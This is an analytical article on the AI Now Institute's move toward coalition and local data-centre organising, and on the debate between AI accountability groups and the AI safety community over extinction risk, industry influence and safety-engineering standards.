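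The reasoning follows from what had happened to the joint policy texts. AI Now and its allies could write a detailed proposal and testify for it, but a member of Congress who ignored them lost nothing, and companies had lobbyists in Washington every day. A nurses' union or a neighbourhood fighting a power plant can turn voters against a politician, and people are easier to organise around their jobs or electricity bills than around the burden of proof for general-purpose models.

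That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. AI Now's coalition credited public outcry. Public pressure surely helped, but state governments also had their own powers to defend, so the vote doesn't clearly show that the new strategy worked.

AI Now changed who it worked with and what it asked them to do, but it continued its policy work. Myers West testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, and another staff member appeared before a House subcommittee the same month.

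### The People's AI Action Plan

On 22 July 2025, AI Now and more than 90 other groups launched the People's AI Action Plan in opposition to the AI plan that President Trump had ordered his administration to produce by the next day. In the launch release, AI Now called Trump's order "a massive handout to the tech industry" and said that companies were helping to write the resulting plan.

The plan contains few instructions. The coalition wanted AI policy to deliver "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". It also wanted teachers, workers, health care providers, parents and affected communities to drive decisions about where AI is used, including decisions never to use some systems. The release leaves the "concrete pathways" to the member organisations, each in its own field.

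This vagueness probably helped the coalition to grow. AI Now, Accountable Tech, Data & Society, DAIR and EPIC all signed as organisations, which they had not done together on any of the four earlier policy texts. Signal did not sign. It was one of Accountable Tech's last joint efforts, as the group announced its closure 23 days later. Other members included the teachers' union AFT, the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East and Memphis Community Against Pollution. It seems unlikely that all of them would have agreed on the Zero Trust rule against cloud companies owning AI.

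AI Now played a large part in this but was not the only organiser. AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* says the institute "helped organize" the statement. Myers West said on a podcast, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, that it "co-convened" the coalition, which by then had over 100 members. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan*, a directory entry last changed in March 2026, puts the membership at more than 130 and names AI Now as the parent organisation.

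The White House went ahead with deregulation. The statement appeared one day before the official plan and could hardly have changed it, so whether the coalition's members went on to work together is a better test of the coalition.

### Data centres and the People's AI Assembly

Data centres gave AI Now an issue that local people already wanted to organise around. A company can release a chatbot nationwide without asking anyone, but it needs land, electricity and permits to build a data centre. Local and state governments control much of that, and residents can attend the hearings.

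AI Now changed its staffing and events accordingly. In October 2025 Alli Finn testified to a committee of the Philadelphia City Council. In December AI Now held a panel of organisers to launch its report on using policy to stop data centre expansion. It has a data centre policy fellow, Sophie Song, and in September 2026 it advertised for a local policy researcher with expertise in land use. May First, a technology cooperative for activist groups, reports that at a webinar the campaign group MediaJustice pointed organisers to AI Now's policy guide.

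The largest public event so far was the People's AI Assembly at Webster Hall, a New York concert venue, on 19 October 2026. AI Now hosted it with More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation that covers working people. Their registration page, *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, carries the notice "Paid for by More Perfect Union Events". None of AI Now's five allies co-hosted the event.

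New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appeared in conversation with the comedian Ilana Glazer. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, also spoke, and AI Now Institute's *Press* lists the writers Arundhati Roy, Naomi Klein and Karen Hao. Klein and Hao had both contributed to the India series. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* that the queue went around the block and the audience booed a video of technology executives.

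Glazer made the most specific request of the night. She asked Mamdani whether he would push Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the state legislature had passed, and he said yes. Hochul had imposed a moratorium by executive order, the first in any state. It pauses new projects that use more than 50 megawatts until a state agency has reviewed the environmental effects of very large data centres. The bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and set renewable energy and labour standards for data centres above 5 megawatts. It would also put the moratorium into law, so a later governor could not simply cancel it.

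Mamdani's promise added pressure to an existing campaign. Six days earlier, the state senator Kristen Gonzalez had called on Hochul to sign the data centre bill and another on chatbots (Gonzalez (2026), in *New York still needs more AI regulation*). As mayor, Mamdani could not sign the state bill himself, and it was still awaiting Hochul's decision when the Assembly took place.

The day after the Assembly, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) reported on a city rule that would make businesses connect customers quickly to a person when a chatbot cannot help them. The city must have been preparing the rule for some time, so the Assembly probably did not cause it.

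Much of the coverage that AI Now lists came from people who had taken part. Klein wrote about the event. Brian Merchant, AI Now's journalist in residence, covered it in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine, which had joined the People's AI Action Plan. After the November midterms he hosted a discussion with Song, with the headline that Americans had voted down data centres. That headline is weaker evidence than an independent count of local votes would be.

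### New partners and new critics

AI Now began inside a university and now works with unions, residents' groups and an elected mayor, whose goals differ. Mamdani has banned chatbots for a year in schools up to eighth grade, but he told the Assembly that all students could benefit from understanding AI. At the MediaJustice webinar, 27 of 90 people voted firmly for reimagining AI for radical ends, and six voted firmly for abolishing it.

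In a post that Yildirim quotes, President Trump attacked the wider movement, describing "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. People who share his view argue that moratoriums would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Mamdani replied that talk of an arms race pushes every human concern aside. This is a fair complaint, but it does not show that the race is imaginary.

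A moratorium also has limits unrelated to China. A company can build in another state, and software that ranks job applicants in New York will run just as well from a data centre in Texas. Stopping construction may give campaigners something to bargain with, but they would still need the laws that AI Now and its allies have been proposing since 2021. Sharing a stage with a mayor also harms AI Now's reputation by making it easier for his opponents to dismiss its research as politics.

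Others think more groups should do the same. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (November 2026), themayadecline, a former manager of Mamdani's election campaign, urged the AI safety community to learn from the populist left. The post describes AI safety as a fight against corporate power, because any law strong enough to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future) would also reduce AI companies' profits.

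## The dispute with the AI safety community

Many people in the accountability groups would distrust that appeal. They complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, that it serves the companies, and that the people who warn of it lack the rigour of established safety engineering. Not everyone makes all of these complaints, and the evidence for each differs.

### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

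In March 2024 Data & Society and AI Now signed a letter to Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, about the new AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in her department. The American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and the digital rights group Fight for the Future also signed. According to Data & Society, the signatories were responding to people in industry and government who focused on "speculative" existential risks. They argued that addressing theoretical risks starts with addressing the ways AI hurts people now. They wanted the institute to define "AI safety" broadly enough to cover every kind of algorithmic harm, and to develop evidence-based ways of measuring those harms.

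They worried that attention is limited. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, replies that concern about one danger of AI usually goes along with concern about others, so people should presume claims of distraction are false.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories on one theme: AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter. Everyone answered all three questions only in the third experiment.

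The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, though that concern rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The main exception was the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. People consistently thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

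This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias. But survey respondents can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, while a Senate committee has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

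Events in Washington only weakly support the complaint. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave NIST much of its work on AI, had sections on civil rights and workers as well as on dangerous models. In 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of NIST's AI Safety Institute, and it had little interest in algorithmic discrimination either. By September 2026, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) was reporting criticism of Congress for ignoring warnings of extinction, so it is unlikely that Congress neglected present harms because it was focused on preventing extinction.

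Competition for money is more plausible, since a donor can spend each dollar only once. But much of the money for AI safety comes from donors who care specifically about existential risk. If they weren't funding AI safety, they might have funded pandemic prevention rather than audits of hiring software.

Some critics go further and say that serious people should not discuss extinction at all while AI is causing harm today. *Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 editorial in Nature that took roughly this view. It argues, as its title suggests, that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence anyone should need before looking into it. That justifies research on extinction, but it doesn't settle how much of a regulator's time the subject should take.

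### Does it serve the companies?

Gebru makes this complaint most forcefully. In a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she said that the heads of AI companies were marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and accused them of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said, meaning that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

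A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is, and a government that believes the warning may turn to the product's makers for advice. If these benefits fully explained the companies' warnings, the companies should have welcomed laws written to prevent catastrophe, which can be checked against their responses to three state bills.

| Bill | Main duties for developers of the largest models | What companies and investors did | Outcome |
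|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, face lawsuits over catastrophic damage | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it | Newsom signed it |
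| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Write a safety plan, report serious incidents | A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president targeted its sponsor | Governor Hochul signed it after changes that weakened it |

SB 1047 fits the complaint least well. The bill addressed the danger of catastrophe, and the safety community campaigned for it while most of the leading companies fought it. On this bill, the people who talked most about extinction were the companies' opponents.

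Gebru says companies want to police themselves and escape liability, which is consistent with their resistance to a bill that exposed them to lawsuits. The two bills that became law mostly require developers to write plans and disclose problems. This record fits the theory that companies prefer light rules, whatever they say about the danger, and counts against the cruder theory that they promote fear to get strict regulation only they can afford. Neither theory bears on whether the danger is real, because a warning can be both true and good for business.

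### Khlaaf and the standards of safety engineering

Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, objects to how people arrive at these claims. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers first establish what a system is for and the conditions it will run in. They list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and then show that safeguards reduce the danger to an agreed level.

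Claims about extinction rarely look like that. Hoes and Gilardi mention an often-cited survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reaches human-level intelligence. A safety engineer could fairly object that this is a poll of opinions, with no analysis of how the disaster would happen.

Khlaaf has been equally critical of claims about existing systems. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Khlaaf called the announcement "a marketing post".

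Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the leap sound dramatic, so it was reasonable to ask for better evidence. But that interest doesn't show that Anthropic made up the ability.

A model that is good at hacking is still far from being able to kill everybody, so Khlaaf's objection is stronger against claims of extinction. The objection shares a weakness with Zero Trust, which is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test it against, and a new model has no history of failures.

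If nobody can do the analysis she wants, a company cannot show that its model is either dangerous or safe. Applied consistently, the burden of proof in Zero Trust would hold back a model whose maker could not rule out losing control of it, which is close to what many people in the safety community want.

### DAIR and Data & Society take different approaches

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the paper on large language models that had led to Gebru's exit from Google. Within days, she and three of her co-authors replied on DAIR's website. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking AI output, but said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these proposals. They wanted companies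 to document their training data and be accountable for what their systems do. Of the four, only Gebru worked at DAIR, though the institute clearly supported the reply.

Gebru also rejects the ideas behind much of the safety movement. In a 2022 essay for WIRED she criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Two years later, in the journal First Monday, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence back to twentieth-century eugenics through seven related ideologies. They proposed building systems with a defined purpose instead, as Gebru later did in her interview for AI Now.

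The history may explain why some people find the idea of superintelligence attractive, but it cannot show whether such a system would be dangerous. It also fits only part of the safety community. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the far future. They consider it equally lazy to reduce AI ethics to algorithmic fairness.

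Data & Society has been more willing to work with institutions that the safety community helped to shape. The 2024 letter advised the AI Safety Institute on how to do its job well. AI Now signed it too, so its scepticism about extinction has not kept it from dealing with safety institutes. Gebru's argument is harder to reconcile with such cooperation, because she objects to the goal of building general systems as well as to the order in which regulators address their risks.

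### How far apart the fields are

Two studies have measured how separate academic research on AI safety is from research on AI ethics, the field closest to the accountability groups. Roytburg and Miller presented *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (unrelated to Khlaaf's paper on military AI) at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to sort the papers and their authors into the two fields. They counted a tie each time two people had written together, and found that 83.1% of ties joined people from the same field.

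That number needs some care because just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields, and the study labels them "mixed". Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of the ties involving a safety researcher stay within safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. These percentages are consistent only if every tie in the calculation is safety with safety, ethics with ethics, or one with the other. So the calculation either leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to one camp, and both choices make the camps look more clearly divided than they are.

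Another of their results suggests a smaller gap. Within five co-author links, a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled at random. The two groups are further apart than chance would make them, but co-authorship still connects them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and research groups. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers with what more capable systems might do. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, weak governance, and results that others cannot reproduce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers start with these shared problems and leave their philosophical differences unresolved for now.

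Neither study covers lobbying or campaigns, where AI Now and its allies do much of their work. People who would not write a paper together can still cooperate in those areas, for example by signing the same letter.

### Where the two sides agree

They have done so several times, beginning with the 2023 brief on the EU AI Act. The same year FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, published a statement calling on policymakers to use the tools researchers already had for making AI safer. More than 250 people signed it, including Gebru, Myers West, Haven of Data & Society and Winters of EPIC, as well as David Krueger, Andrew Critch, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Roman Yampolskiy, who work on AI safety. They signed as individuals, with affiliations listed only for identification.

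The statement was easy for both sides to accept because signing it didn't commit anyone to a view on which risks matter most. It refers to harms from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability" and doesn't mention extinction.

Accountable Tech supported the RAISE Act, which safety groups also wanted, but the organisation closed four months before Hochul signed it. AI Now's and EPIC's positions on the three state bills are less clear. Neither sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53, whose sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, a youth-led group. Not sponsoring a bill does not mean opposing it, and both AI Now and EPIC had other priorities in the states, such as privacy and data centres.

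Opposition to federal preemption, which would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules, brought the two sides closer together. At a House hearing in May 2025, Kak testified against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. EPIC also opposed the ban, as did Encode and other groups concerned with catastrophic risk. AI Now and EPIC wanted to protect state laws on discrimination and privacy, and the safety groups wanted to protect bills like RAISE, so both could defend states' power to regulate AI without agreeing on how states should use it.

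In March 2026 a much stranger alliance formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute. The declaration's endorsers range from Ralph Nader to Steve Bannon. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They also oppose AI monopolies, want developers to be liable for defects, and want companies to test chatbots before release "like drugs". Much of this resembles Zero Trust AI Governance.

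None of the six organisations endorsed the Declaration. Whittaker signed it as an individual, with her Signal title listed. Design It For Us, where Accountable Tech's leaders put their remaining effort, signed as an organisation.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition followed on 15 September, with more than 50 member organisations, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). AI Now is not a member. None of the six sits on the steering committee, which the coalition lists as the research institute Mila, Omidyar, Ergo Impact, the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. Omidyar also funds Data & Society, but this does not make Data & Society a coalition partner. The Future of Life Institute's prominent role may have discouraged AI Now from joining, though it did not stop Whittaker from endorsing the Declaration.

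### The extinction debate of autumn 2026

The coalition launched during the most prominent debate so far about whether AI could cause human extinction. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The AI Tipping Point* that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn public attention to AI safety. Other prominent researchers backed his warning about extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

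On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, noted that none of the three steps he proposed would slow development much on its own. People who think the warnings serve the companies could cite this as support. Coxon's resignation is harder for them to explain, because a researcher who quits gives up a salary and gains nothing from the company's marketing.

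Critics quickly revived the complaint about distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Fight for the Future, which had signed the 2024 letter with AI Now and Data & Society, took a different position the same day. Its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the industry could not regulate itself but was right that its technology was dangerous. She wanted strict rules to address the harm companies had already done and prevent more.

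Gebru did not move in that direction. She had just won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel", and said in the Democracy Now! interview that claims of existential risk were overblown. On 5 November she appeared on the podcast episode *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), whose host asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

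AI Now was also sceptical, but on narrower grounds. When OpenAI's head of global affairs published an essay on policy, Kate Brennan of AI Now told TechCrunch that a private company was promoting policies for its own benefit. Khlaaf spoke to WIRED on 10 November, and AI Now summarised her as separating real concerns about AI safety from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She pointed again to the established methods of risk assessment. A convincing analysis of how people might lose control of an AI system would answer much of Khlaaf's objection but not Gebru's, because Gebru thinks companies should not be trying to build such a system at all.
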